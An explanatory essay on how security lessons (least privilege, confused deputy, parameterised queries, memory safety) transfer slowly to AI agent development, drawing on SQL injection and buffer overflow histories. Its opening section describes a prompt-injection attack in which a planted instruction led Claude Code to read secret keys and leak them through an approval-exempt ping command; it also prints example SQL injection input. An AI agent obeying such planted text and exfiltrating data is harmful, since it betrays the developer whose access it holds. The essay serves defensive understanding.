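# Why engineering knowledge is slow to reach AI agent development

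## How engineering knowledge moves between fields, and why it may not

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending email, and software carries them out. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent acts through tools, which are functions or outside services that it can call to read or change something. Agents are new, but many of their faults also occur in older systems, and engineers in other fields worked out remedies for some of these faults decades ago. Whether the remedies reach agent developers depends on knowledge transfer, in which one field adopts methods or principles established in another and changes its practice, rather than only citing them.

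Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a fault of this kind. An attacker could hide an instruction in a code file that made the agent open another file, where the developer kept secret access keys, and then run `ping`, a command that checks whether a distant computer responds. The command first looks up the computer by sending its name to a directory service, so a name that contained a stolen key carried the key to the attacker's server. Anthropic had made the agent ask a human before running many commands that could send data out, but had mistakenly exempted `ping`. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities and smaller firms, matches this attack and ten others to long-established security principles. All eleven let information flow somewhere it should not have gone, and in at least six the agent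 had more access than its task required, a fault that an operating-system engineer of the 1970s would have recognised.

### What computer security already knew

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles for computers that hold many people's information.

| Principle | What it asks of a designer |
|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection simple enough to inspect and test |
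| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless something explicitly permits it |
| Complete mediation | Check every access, every time |
| Open design | Do not depend on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism |
| Separation of privilege | Where possible, require two independent keys or approvals |
| Least privilege | Give a program or person only the permissions the task requires |
| Least common mechanism | Have users share as little machinery as possible |
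| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy enough that people use it correctly by habit |

Even within computer security, some of the eight principles caught on better than others. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had not thrived. He also noted that some modern textbooks leave out lists of principles. Even a newcomer who studied security conscientiously could have missed some of the eight.

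The other idea that bears on Claude Code's fault is the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated customers' source code into a form the machine could run, was in a directory called SYSX. It wrote statistics on how customers used the programming language to a file in that directory called STAT, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in SYSX. Customers could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output.

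The company kept its billing records in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected each. The compiler could refuse file names in other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. After that, the compiler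 had authority from both the company and the customer, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file.

Tymshare first added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The company gives the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer passes it a capability for the output file instead of typing a name. A customer who has no capability for BILL cannot pass one on, so the attack fails even if nobody foresaw it.

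Claude Code was in the same position as the compiler. It held the developer's access to keys and to the network, and used that access for whoever had written the code file. Hardy's remedy carries over only partly, because his compiler was fixed code that could be relied on to use the customer's capability for the customer's output. A language model chooses which capability to use each time, and an attacker's text can influence that choice.

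### The steps of transfer

Five things must happen for an old remedy to change practice in a new field. The remedy must exist, and the newcomers must hear of it, judge it relevant to their problem, and apply it. It must then work in its new setting. A measure that helps with one step may not help with another. A better textbook can help developers who have never heard of least privilege, but not those who know the principle and find it hard to enforce. Claude Code's developers had evidently reached the step of applying a remedy. They kept a list of commands that could run without approval, which is close to the principle of fail-safe defaults, but a wrong entry on the list defeated the safeguard.

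The adoption lag is the time between a remedy's publication and its becoming normal practice in the field that needs it. Researchers cannot tell from a long lag alone which step failed, and they have proposed quite different explanations.

### Why transfer fails

One explanation is that people who know little about a subject struggle to see how it could help them. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use, and argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Its evidence includes studies of individuals. Students who had already learned the programming language Pascal, for instance, learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they better understood the concepts behind the commands.

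A firm therefore needs some absorptive capacity to recognize that it should acquire more. In a fast-moving field, a firm that doesn't invest in it early may never catch up, which Cohen and Levinthal called lockout. Hiring one well-read expert only partly solves the problem, because the expert's colleagues need enough background to understand what the expert tells them. An agent start-up full of machine-learning specialists, none of whom has worked on an operating system, would have this problem.

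Their statistical test was indirect, because it measured research spending and not whether firms had learned any particular lesson. In data on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers, spending rose more with the relevance of basic science, which firms find harder to absorb, than with the relevance of applied science. This pattern would be expected if firms do research partly to stay able to learn.

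Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, came closer to measuring transfer itself. He studied 122 attempts to copy a superior practice from one unit of a company to another, in eight companies including Chevron and Rank Xerox. For these transfers, he collected 271 questionnaires from the units that had the practice, the units receiving it and third parties. The questions covered difficulties at four stages: deciding on the transfer, putting it in place, bringing it up to satisfactory performance and making it routine. He then weighted the possible causes to find the combination that best tracked the difficulties.

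In Szulanski's analysis of such failures, the recipient's lack of absorptive capacity had the largest weight, 0.53. Causal ambiguity (nobody can say exactly why the practice works) had a weight of 0.34, and a distant or laborious relationship between the two units had 0.33. Managers usually blame motivation, including jealousy between divisions, poor incentives and reluctance to use anything "not invented here", but the recipient's lack of motivation had a weight of 0.18 and the source's only 0.05.

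Because of missing answers, Szulanski's main calculation used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires, although the same three causes ranked highest when he dropped one measure and could use 142. The study shows only correlation, and he acknowledged that it largely missed abandoned transfers. He also chose companies that had strong incentives to share practices and were already trying to, so motivation may have varied less there than it does among competing start-ups. His result is good evidence that willing people still struggle to move knowledge, but weaker evidence that unwillingness is seldom the problem.

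Differences in vocabulary can also stop a lesson from reaching people who would be willing to use it. Cohen and Levinthal observed that a group with its own specialised language communicates well internally but may lose touch with outside knowledge. Hardy wrote about compilers, access lists and capabilities, and a developer whose agent has just obeyed a malicious web page has little reason to search for any of those words. Many practitioners do not search research papers at all. *Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice* (Kotti, Gousios and Spinellis, 2022) describes interviews at ten companies about research on software teams spread across several countries. The practitioners considered the research useful, but none of them had consulted it; they relied on books, blogs, forums and past experience. In a separate survey that Kotti and colleagues summarise, 512 Microsoft practitioners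 rated 571 research papers, and 71% of the ratings were "essential" or "worthwhile". Together, these results suggest that much knowledge is lost before anyone judges its relevance, though a high rating does not show that a practitioner would act on the paper.

Pressure to ship first can also keep engineering knowledge from spreading. In *Software Engineering* (1979), Boehm estimated that developers ignored the recent lessons of their own discipline roughly half the time. He considered causes including rapid technological change, gaps in education and resistance to disciplined methods. Pfleeger noted in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (1999) that half of Hewlett-Packard's 1997 revenue came from products less than two years old. A company that relies on such new products cannot wait ten years for evidence that a method works.

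Haste makes firms adopt untested methods as well as ignore good ones. Pfleeger described organisations that bought their programmers automated design tools which soon disappeared from the market. Zelkowitz, Wallace and Binkley complained in *Impediments to Software Engineering Technology Transfer* that the industry often adopted technologies without convincing evidence while ignoring others that had published data behind them. If that is right, the way firms choose methods is as much a problem as their haste.

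Finally, an established lesson may not fit agents. Least privilege assumes that somebody can say in advance what a program needs. The developer of a phone app can, because the app performs a fixed set of tasks. An agent has no fixed program, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out, and there is often no developer who could write the access rules for a given task. There is only a user, who types a request in ordinary language and may know nothing about security. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds a difficulty that arises even when every permission looks reasonable. A review that checks permissions one at a time will miss that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access, and that several agents that can influence one another may together do what none could do alone.

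Neither work concludes that developers should drop least privilege, and the 2025 paper calls it a necessary part of any defence, but the mechanism has to change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes least privilege its first principle for autonomous agents, but adapts it by asking developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than the agent's lasting identity, adjust them as the task changes, and require explicit authorisation for any increase. Claiming that a principle doesn't apply to one's own field is also a convenient excuse, so it matters who makes the claim. Here, some of the people describing the misfit are security researchers who have worked with these principles for decades and want agents to adopt them.

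### How long adoption takes

Redwine and Riddle's *Software Technology Maturation* (1985) gives the best-known estimate for software. It traces technologies of the 1960s and 1970s, including Unix, structured programming and compiler construction, through six phases from basic research to popularisation, which it marks at the points where a technology had reached 40% and then 70% of the technical community. Pfleeger reports from their results that a technology needed 15 to 20 years to become ready for general use. The fastest took 11 years, the slowest 23, and the mean was 17. Once developers had a working version, the technology took a further 7.5 years on average to become widely available.

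Pfleeger mainly criticized them for counting very different things as a "technology", from a programming concept to an Air Force regulation. According to Locklear's *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (2019), they acknowledged that they had too few cases to establish a typical course, and that one technology's timeline could hardly predict another's.

Later figures are similar. Kotti and colleagues cite a finding that some original ideas in software research took up to 15–20 years to reach industrial practice. In human-computer interaction, *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) found that the research papers cited in patents were 10.5 years old on average, and that the gap was growing. But a patent citation is weak evidence of use, and the gap depended on who added the citation. Papers cited by inventors averaged 11.8 years old, while those added by patent examiners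 averaged only 6.

Medicine also has a 17-year figure for how long research evidence takes to reach clinical practice. The match with Redwine and Riddle is probably a coincidence. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found few that measured the same interval. One widely quoted 17-year estimate came from adding up separate studies of different stages. One of those studies reported a range of 6 to 13 years, and when Morris and colleagues allowed for that range, the total became 17 to 23 years.

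All these studies follow a new idea as it matures, mostly within its own field, but least privilege was already mature when the first agent developers needed it. Counting from 1975 gives a lag of half a century, most of which passed before anyone was building agents on language models. When a field is younger than the remedy, it is more useful to count from when the field first has the problem until developers routinely do something different, not until the remedy appears in a consensus document.

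### Four questions, and the trouble with hindsight

Histories as different as those of web databases and operating theatres become comparable when the same four questions go to each.

1. What did people already know, and in what words?
2. Who could have carried the knowledge across?
3. What delayed it, and at which step?
4. What finally changed practice?

Knowledge often spreads through people. Pfleeger reports a scheme of routes by which technology reaches its users, in which personal contact with the developers was the most common and most effective. The other routes were publication, convenient packaging, promotion by a supplier, and outside rules. She matched these routes to different kinds of adopter. Enthusiasts will try a risky idea because someone they know recommends it, cautious firms want it packaged and proven, and the last to adopt usually do so only when required to. A route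 that works for a few early adopters may therefore have little effect on the majority.

Cases chosen because something went wrong exaggerate how obvious the remedy was. After a theft or a deleted database, anyone can find the old paper that described the fault, but it is much harder to find the other papers that competed for attention at the time and turned out not to matter. Such cases also leave out lessons that reached a new field promptly, because those lessons left no incident to study. Cohen and Levinthal similarly argue that when outside ideas lie too far from what a firm knows, rejecting them may be "pathological behavior only in retrospect", because each earlier decision about what to learn was reasonable when the firm made it. Szulanski's sample has the opposite bias, since it consists mostly of transfers that survived, so neither it nor a sample of failures can show how often transfer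 fails.

A fairer test uses only what a competent developer could have found and understood before the failure, and also counts what else that developer would have adopted by following the same rule. Deferring to established practice can also do harm. Morris and colleagues cite lidocaine, which doctors widely gave to heart attack patients as a preventive measure for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

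## SQL injection on the early web

SQL injection is an attack on programs, most often websites, that store information in a database. The attacker types part of a database command into an ordinary form, and the database runs it. The remedy is simple and reliable, and the first well-known article about the flaw, published in 1998, recommended a version of it. Most websites that needed the remedy did not use it for more than a decade afterward.

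### How the attack works

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose that a site keeps its members in a table called `users`, and that its login page asks for a name and a password. The developer's code builds the following command, replacing each bracketed gap with whatever the visitor typed:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '[name]' AND password = '[password]'
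```

If Alice types `alice` and `tulip`, the database looks for a row that matches both, and the site logs her in if there is one. (A real site should store only a scrambled form of the password, which this example leaves out.) Another visitor, who does not know Alice's password, types `alice' --` as the name and leaves the password blank. The command becomes:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND password = ''
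```

The visitor's apostrophe closes the quotation that the developer opened. Two hyphens start a comment, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check, and the site logs the visitor in as Alice. A member called O'Brien could trigger the same fault by accident, though he would probably see only an error message.

Injection is the general name for attacks in which a program carries out text supplied as data as if it were an instruction. The flaw can arise wherever code joins trusted instructions and untrusted text into one string and passes it to something that interprets the whole. A parameterised query avoids this by fixing the structure of the command before any user data arrives:

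```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

The program supplies the two values separately. The database then searches for a member whose name is literally `alice' --` and finds nobody. The developer does not have to guess what an attacker might type. Programmers also call this a prepared statement, because the database can prepare the command before it receives the values. However, a parameter can stand only for a value, not for a table name or any other part of the command's structure.

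### A flaw published with its remedy

*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* appeared in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on Christmas Day 1998, under Jeff Forristal's pseudonym, rain.forest.puppy. Forristal showed that Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 accepted several commands on one line, so a visitor to a website could add a command to the one the developer had written. A colleague had reported this to Microsoft, and by Forristal's account the company replied that it was not a problem. Microsoft had a point, since accepting several commands at once was a feature and the fault lay in the web pages that built them. But Microsoft was at least as well placed as any other company to warn developers, because it supplied the tools for building those pages and its web server came with a sample file that had the same weakness.

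Forristal suggested several protections. Developers could double every apostrophe in a visitor's text, because the database reads two apostrophes as one literal apostrophe, and could check that numbers contained only digits. He preferred to keep raw SQL out of web pages altogether and instead call procedures stored in the database, passing them the visitor's input as parameters. Readers of *Phrack* therefore had both the attack and a remedy close to the modern one. The material came after several pages on other faults in web software, and Forristal said he had not tested any other make of database.

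Parameters were older than the web. Database programmers used them partly for speed, since a database can analyse a command once and run it many times with different values. Java's standard database interface included prepared statements from its first release in 1997. However, many beginners built their first websites in PHP, usually with a MySQL database. PHP had no built-in support for prepared statements with MySQL until version 5 in 2004, more than five years after the warning.

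Meanwhile, knowledge of the flaw spread mainly among security researchers, who had not settled on a name for it. Forristal wrote of "piggybacking" commands, while *SQL insertion*, an early paper from the security firm SensePost, described the topic as one that people had touched on but never studied in depth. Even specialists' own sites were vulnerable, and in *How I hacked PacketStorm* (2000) Forristal explained how he had used the flaw to break into the forum of a well-known security site. Litchfield's *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, a paper for the 2001 Black Hat security conference, called the flaw "all too common" and blamed developers' poor understanding or complete ignorance of it.

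Criminals were also slow to learn how to exploit the flaw broadly. At the end of 2009, an IBM research manager told eWeek, in *An Unpleasant Anniversary*, that criminals had worked this out only in the previous year or year and a half. The attacks peaked around 2010, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The article mainly argues that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection. By 2010 SQL had become a core part of many websites, and David C judges that few of them had dealt with the risk. Counting from Forristal's article, the adoption lag was at least twelve years.

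### Why developers took so long

Some of the delay looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Forristal later told Kerner, in *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?*, that few websites used full SQL Server databases in the late 1990s and many used Microsoft's simpler Access. A developer who read the *Phrack* article in 1999 could reasonably have thought that other flaws it described were more urgent. This excuse was much weaker by the mid-2000s, when database-driven sites were common and several languages had convenient prepared statements.

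Most developers probably never made such a judgement, because they had not heard of the flaw. Many early web developers taught themselves from tutorials that built queries by pasting strings together. Later experiments on tutorials and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow suggest that people copy insecure examples. Pasting strings together is the obvious way to write a query for anyone who has just learned to join two strings, and it works in every test with an ordinary name. In the 2003 eWeek column *Inoculating Yourself Against SQL Injection*, the writer admitted to having written such code and asked, "who knew at the time?" Only a small group had followed security research for the previous four years and knew about the flaw.

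Partial fixes caused further trouble. Microsoft's Internet Database Connector, an early tool for linking web pages to databases, automatically doubled the apostrophes in a visitor's text. This would have stopped the attack on Alice's account, but Forristal pointed out that it did not protect numeric inputs, because SQL does not put numbers in quotation marks. If a page looked up a phone number, a visitor could type a second command after the number without needing an apostrophe. PHP had a similar feature called magic quotes, which put a backslash before quotation marks in incoming form data. It had the same gap, and it also damaged text that was never going to a database, so stray backslashes appeared in people's names. PHP's developers removed it in 2012.

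Both features worked automatically, but they were still unsafe because they altered incoming text before anything could determine where in a command it would end up. They also gave developers a reason to believe that somebody else had solved the problem.

The firms that wrote vulnerable code often did not suffer most of the harm it caused. In 2023, the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection to steal data from users of MOVEit, a file-transfer product for organisations. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) reports the security firm Emsisoft's count of 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people affected. Few of those people could have known that their records passed through MOVEit, let alone checked how it built its queries. After the attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI complained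 in *FBI, H-ISAC TLP Clear Secure by Design Alert* (2024) that manufacturers were still shipping products with the flaw, even though it had been widely known and effective remedies had existed for two decades. By then, ignorance could no longer explain much of the delay, at least among established software companies.

### Telling developers: OWASP and its Top 10

Volunteers led by Mark Curphey founded the Open Web Application Security Project, or OWASP, in 2001 to collect and publish free advice on securing web applications. Its best-known product is the Top 10, a ranked list of risks that first appeared in 2003. According to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), OWASP originally meant the list to show developers, their managers and security reviewers which vulnerabilities needed immediate repair. The first edition ranked unvalidated input first and injection sixth. Injection was first by 2010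 and stayed there until 2021.

The OWASP Top 10 gave people outside security research a common name for the flaw and a short document that managers could ask suppliers about. The payment card standard PCI DSS drew on OWASP's guidance and made some of it a contractual requirement. But a developer who knows from the list to look for injection still has to find the vulnerable query among the hundreds in their program. The list has also become less specific over the years. NVISO, a security firm that tests applications by attacking them, notes that half the categories now each cover more than 30 distinct weaknesses, and that OWASP presents the list mainly as a way to raise awareness.

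### Changing what happens by default

A safe default is a setting, library or language that provides protection unless the developer deliberately turns it off. For SQL, the most important safe defaults came with web frameworks, which provide ready-made code for building sites. Ruby on Rails appeared in 2004 and Django in 2005. A developer using either can usually look up a user by name in the framework's own programming language, and the framework writes the parameterised query, even if the developer has never heard of SQL injection. In the experience of NVISO's testers, a developer using such frameworks almost has to make an extra effort to introduce the flaw.

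Evidence from the 2008 attacks is at least consistent with this. In *Microsoft Responds to the SQL Injection Problem*, Seltzer (2008) recalled a security executive's warning the previous autumn that sites built on many open-source tools or on Microsoft's older technologies were most at risk. Older sites may also have had less careful owners, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

The best measurements of a safe default concern a related flaw, cross-site scripting, in which the attacker's text goes into a web page instead of a database command. *Securing the Tangled Web* (Kern, 2014) gives the example of a photo-sharing site that shows visitors the titles of other people's albums. If an attacker puts code in a title and the site copies it into the page unchanged, each visitor's browser runs that code with the visitor's access to the site. The usual protection is escaping, which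 replaces characters that have a special meaning in a web page. For instance, `<` becomes `&lt;`, which the browser displays as an ordinary `<`.

The right protection depends on where the text will go. Replacing `<` is enough inside a paragraph, but it doesn't help with a link whose address begins with `javascript:`, because the browser runs whatever follows as code. Kern, who worked on security at Google, found that developer training and security review helped there. Neither gave much confidence that a large application was free of the flaw, because untrusted text could reach a page through hundreds or thousands of paths.

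Google responded by having software choose the escaping. Developers already built pages from templates, which have gaps for a program to fill. The new template software used the surrounding page to work out which escaping each gap required and applied it every time, and developers could not switch it off. Where text legitimately contained formatting, such as bold type in a user's profile, the program had to hold it as a type of value called SafeHtml, which only a small amount of security-reviewed code could create. Automated checks rejected code that wrote to the page by other means and directed its author to the safe alternative.

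One of Google's largest applications, with more than 1,000 templates, switched to this system in early 2013. Developers had recorded 31 cross-site scripting bugs in it during 2012. They recorded four in the year to mid-2014, all in the first half of that period. In another large application that was only partly converted, the number fell from 21 to nine. Kern called these observations anecdotal because changes in the code or in developers' education could also have affected the counts. Data from two applications with no comparison group cannot rule out those explanations, although the larger fall was in the application that had finished converting.

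Ten years later, *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024) reported results for far more software. Large Google applications such as Gmail used to have tens of these bugs a year each, according to the paper, whereas all the applications built on the protected frameworks now had a total in the low single digits. Google treated SQL the same way. The functions that its developers use to query its Spanner database accept only a type called TrustedSqlString, not an ordinary string. A program can build a TrustedSqlString from text the developer wrote but not from text a visitor typed, so a developer who tries to paste in a visitor's name gets an error before the program runs. Kern described SQL injection as "essentially a nonissue" in Google's internal code, though he gave no earlier count for comparison. A small team of security engineers maintains the whole system for many thousands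 of developers.

### How common the flaw is now

Recent rankings of SQL injection seem to conflict, mainly because they count different things. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), SQL injection rose from third to second, behind cross-site scripting. In OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which uses data on more than 2.8 million applications, injection as a whole fell from third to fifth. OWASP describes SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact.

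| Ranking | What it is based on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE, Top 25, 2025 | Published records of vulnerabilities, and their severity | SQL injection 2nd, up from 3rd |
| OWASP, Top 10, 2025 | Share of tested applications with a flaw, its severity, and a survey | All injection 5th, down from 3rd |

MITRE's figures are a poor guide to whether the flaw is spreading. Records of SQL injection rose by almost 1,000 in a year, but MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) notes that records of most weaknesses rose, that more of the organisations publishing them now state the type of flaw, and that the counting method changed. Criminals seem to be using the flaw less. It ranked eighth in MITRE's list of weaknesses by known attacks (2024) and was no longer in the top ten a year later (MITRE, 2025).

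David C writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites. This can be true even though it ranks second in the Top 25, because published records mostly concern software products that many customers install, and seldom a single company's own site. Some of those are security products. In 2025 CISA added an SQL injection vulnerability in FortiWeb to its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. FortiWeb is a firewall that companies buy to protect their web applications from attacks of this kind.

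In August 2026 CISA published a review of two years of vulnerabilities. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that 41.5% of the catalogued vulnerabilities belong to types of flaw that have been on MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019. CISA says these flaws persist because of organisational culture, and wants manufacturers to eliminate whole classes of flaw instead of fixing instances one at a time.

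### Awareness or safe defaults?

Kern argues for safe defaults because developers have so many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a program has 1,000 places where a developer must remember to protect a piece of text, and the developer has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of forgetting each time. The chance of at least one flaw is then about 63%, and an attacker may need only one. Training can lower the error rate but is unlikely to reduce it to zero, and new employees start with a higher rate. Google's experience supports this argument, since its developers were already better informed than most and the bugs continued until the tools changed.

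OWASP has warned about both SQL injection and cross-site scripting since its first Top 10, so developers have had similar chances to learn of them. Yet it now describes cross-site scripting as frequent and SQL injection as infrequent. One plausible reason is that a single remedy, the parameterised query, covers nearly every use of SQL, while the escaping a web page needs varies with the context. In 2014 Kern found that most automatic template systems ignored that context. But web pages also offer many more places to make the mistake, so the comparison only suggests that the simpler remedy made the difference.

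For the web as a whole, the evidence cannot separate the effects of the two influences. The first Top 10, convenient prepared statements in PHP and the first popular frameworks with safe queries all arrived between 2003 and 2005, and the worst attacks followed a few years later. Any of these could have contributed to the later decline. David C credits better defaults but says a decade of compromises and data leaks led to them, and he gives no figures that isolate the effect of either.

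Awareness and defaults also depended on each other. Somebody had to understand injection to write a framework that prevents it, and a manager who had heard of the Top 10 had a reason to pay for moving old code to such a framework. Warnings may have helped mostly by reaching the relatively few people who write libraries. Frameworks also let developers write raw SQL for unusual queries, and a developer who does so without having heard of injection is as exposed as developers were in 1998.

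Google could also go further than most, because it controls its own code and could forbid the unsafe method. Its results are therefore stronger evidence for defaults that a company enforces than for a safe library that developers are free to ignore. PHP's maintainers could not rewrite other people's websites. They kept the old MySQL functions, which did not support parameters, until 2015, so a developer could copy a query from an old tutorial and see it work. The replacement functions still accept commands built by joining strings.

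## Buffer overflows at Microsoft and in Android

A buffer overflow is a fault in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, and overwrites whatever is next to it. Security specialists understood the danger by 1972, and the remedy, checking that the data fits before writing it, is as simple as the one for SQL injection. Thirty years later, Microsoft stopped work on Windows to train its engineers to avoid this and other flaws. Google later changed the language in which developers write new code for Android, its phone operating system, instead.

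### How the attack works

A C program that reads a name might set aside 16 bytes of memory, called a buffer, to hold it.

1. The program calls a function to read the name. The computer stores a return address near the buffer, so that it knows where to resume when the function ends.
2. An attacker sends 200 bytes. The function copies them all, because C does not check whether they fit.
3. The extra bytes spill over the neighbouring memory and replace the return address with one that the attacker chose.
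4. When the function ends, the computer jumps to that address. If it points to the bytes that the attacker sent, the computer runs them as a program.

As in injection, the computer runs data as instructions. The attacker gains the program's permissions, so the usual target is a program with administrator permissions, as Cowan, Wagle and colleagues explain in *Buffer Overflows*.

A C programmer can prevent the attack by checking the length of every input. A memory-safe language does these checks automatically, so the programmer cannot forget them. It also prevents related faults, such as using memory after the program has released it.

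### Thirty years of warnings

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described an operating system that copied data to and from users' memory without properly checking the addresses. A user could overwrite part of the system with new code and take over the machine. The attack used a bad address instead of overlong text, but the missing check had the same result. Anderson also argued that such faults would persist because so many people worked on an operating system that somebody was almost certain to leave out an important check.

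Secrecy may have slowed the response, although the Air Force had cleared Anderson's report for public release and the flaw had made headlines in 1988. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) credits Aleph One, the pseudonymous author of a 1996 tutorial, with prompting the defences that later appeared in compilers and operating systems by discussing the attack openly.

On 2 November that year, a worm written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, spread across the internet, copying itself from one computer to another. One way it got in was through a small service that reported who was using a computer. The service read requests with `gets`, a C function that never checks the length of its input. The worm hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). CERIAS's *Reflecting on the Internet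 Worm at 35* (2023), an article from Purdue University's security research centre, estimates that probably fewer than 100,000 computers were connected at the time.

Within six weeks DARPA (1988), the Pentagon's research agency, announced a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), with a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre was to put experts in touch with the victims of an attack, help find and repair vulnerabilities, and make users more aware of security. DARPA also expected it to help with technology transfer. However, CERT had no authority over how software companies wrote their code.

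At the end of the 1990s, overflows were still so common that Cowan and colleagues called them the vulnerability of the decade. *Buffer Overflows* (2015), The Morning Paper's summary of their work, describes an overflow in the printing program `lprm` that an audit for such flaws had missed. Many older computers prevented anything stored in a data area from running, which would have blocked the attack described above, but later designers gave up this protection for speed.

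In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's software. Code Red exploited a buffer overflow in the company's web server, while Nimda relied mainly on other flaws.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft already employed people who knew the remedies. Michael Howard was on a small team that advised its developers on security, one group at a time. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), he recalls that the approach worked well but could not reach the whole company, and that developers kept asking the same basic questions. He and a colleague, David LeBlanc, wrote a book to answer them. Steve Lipner, who created the next stage of the programme, had contributed an appendix to Anderson's report in 1972. In CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, he said that by late 2001 the existing training and reviews were clearly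 not enough.

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent every Microsoft employee a memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduces in full. He wrote that when new features conflicted with security, "we need to choose security". His reasons were partly commercial, since he feared customers would not adopt the company's new .NET platform unless they trusted it. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, called it Microsoft's third security initiative in a year and thought it had a better chance of succeeding than the others, partly because it came from Gates himself.

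Microsoft then took more than 8,500 engineers off their normal work to look for security flaws in Windows. It planned to stop for 30 days, but the halt lasted nearly two months and cost at least $100 million, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Information Security News' *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (2002). Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, put the halt at 10 to 12 weeks. Every Windows engineer and several thousand others were trained in secure programming, Gates wrote in an email quoted in InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*.

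In 2004 the company's leaders approved a permanent version, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) explains how it worked. A central security team gave each product group an adviser. During design, the group listed what an attacker might want and how the attacker could reach it. The security team considered this exercise, called threat modelling, the most valuable part of the SDL. Programmers then scanned their code with tools that detect common mistakes, fed the program malformed input to see whether it failed, and reviewed one another's work. The central team did a final review before release. Engineers also had to take security training every year.

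The SDL applied to any product that handled personal data, connected to a network or was meant for use in organisations. Microsoft exempted little besides stand-alone products such as games for very young children. In eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, Howard called the SDL "absolutely mandatory" and said the order came from Gates and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer.

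### What the bulletins showed

In 2004 Microsoft published counts of its security bulletins, the notices it issued with repairs, from before and after the first of these changes.

| Product | Periods compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on the market (serious bulletins only) | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
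| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

Microsoft decided which of its own bulletins were serious. Its staff re-rated the older bulletins because the rating system had changed since Windows 2000, according to the company's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004). Neowin's *Windows Server 2003 Security Record Questioned* reports that Joe Wilcox, an analyst at Jupiter Research, disputed the Windows figures.

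A bulletin can also cover more than one flaw. One from April 2004 covered 14, and Netcraft's *Exploit Targets Windows SSL Vulnerability* quotes Wilcox calling the practice "security by PR". Directions on Microsoft (2004) reported a more practical reason, that combining repairs made downloads smaller, and said the grouping began that month. The 320 days for Windows Server 2003 had ended in March, so grouping can hardly explain the fall from 40 to nine, but it makes later counts harder to interpret.

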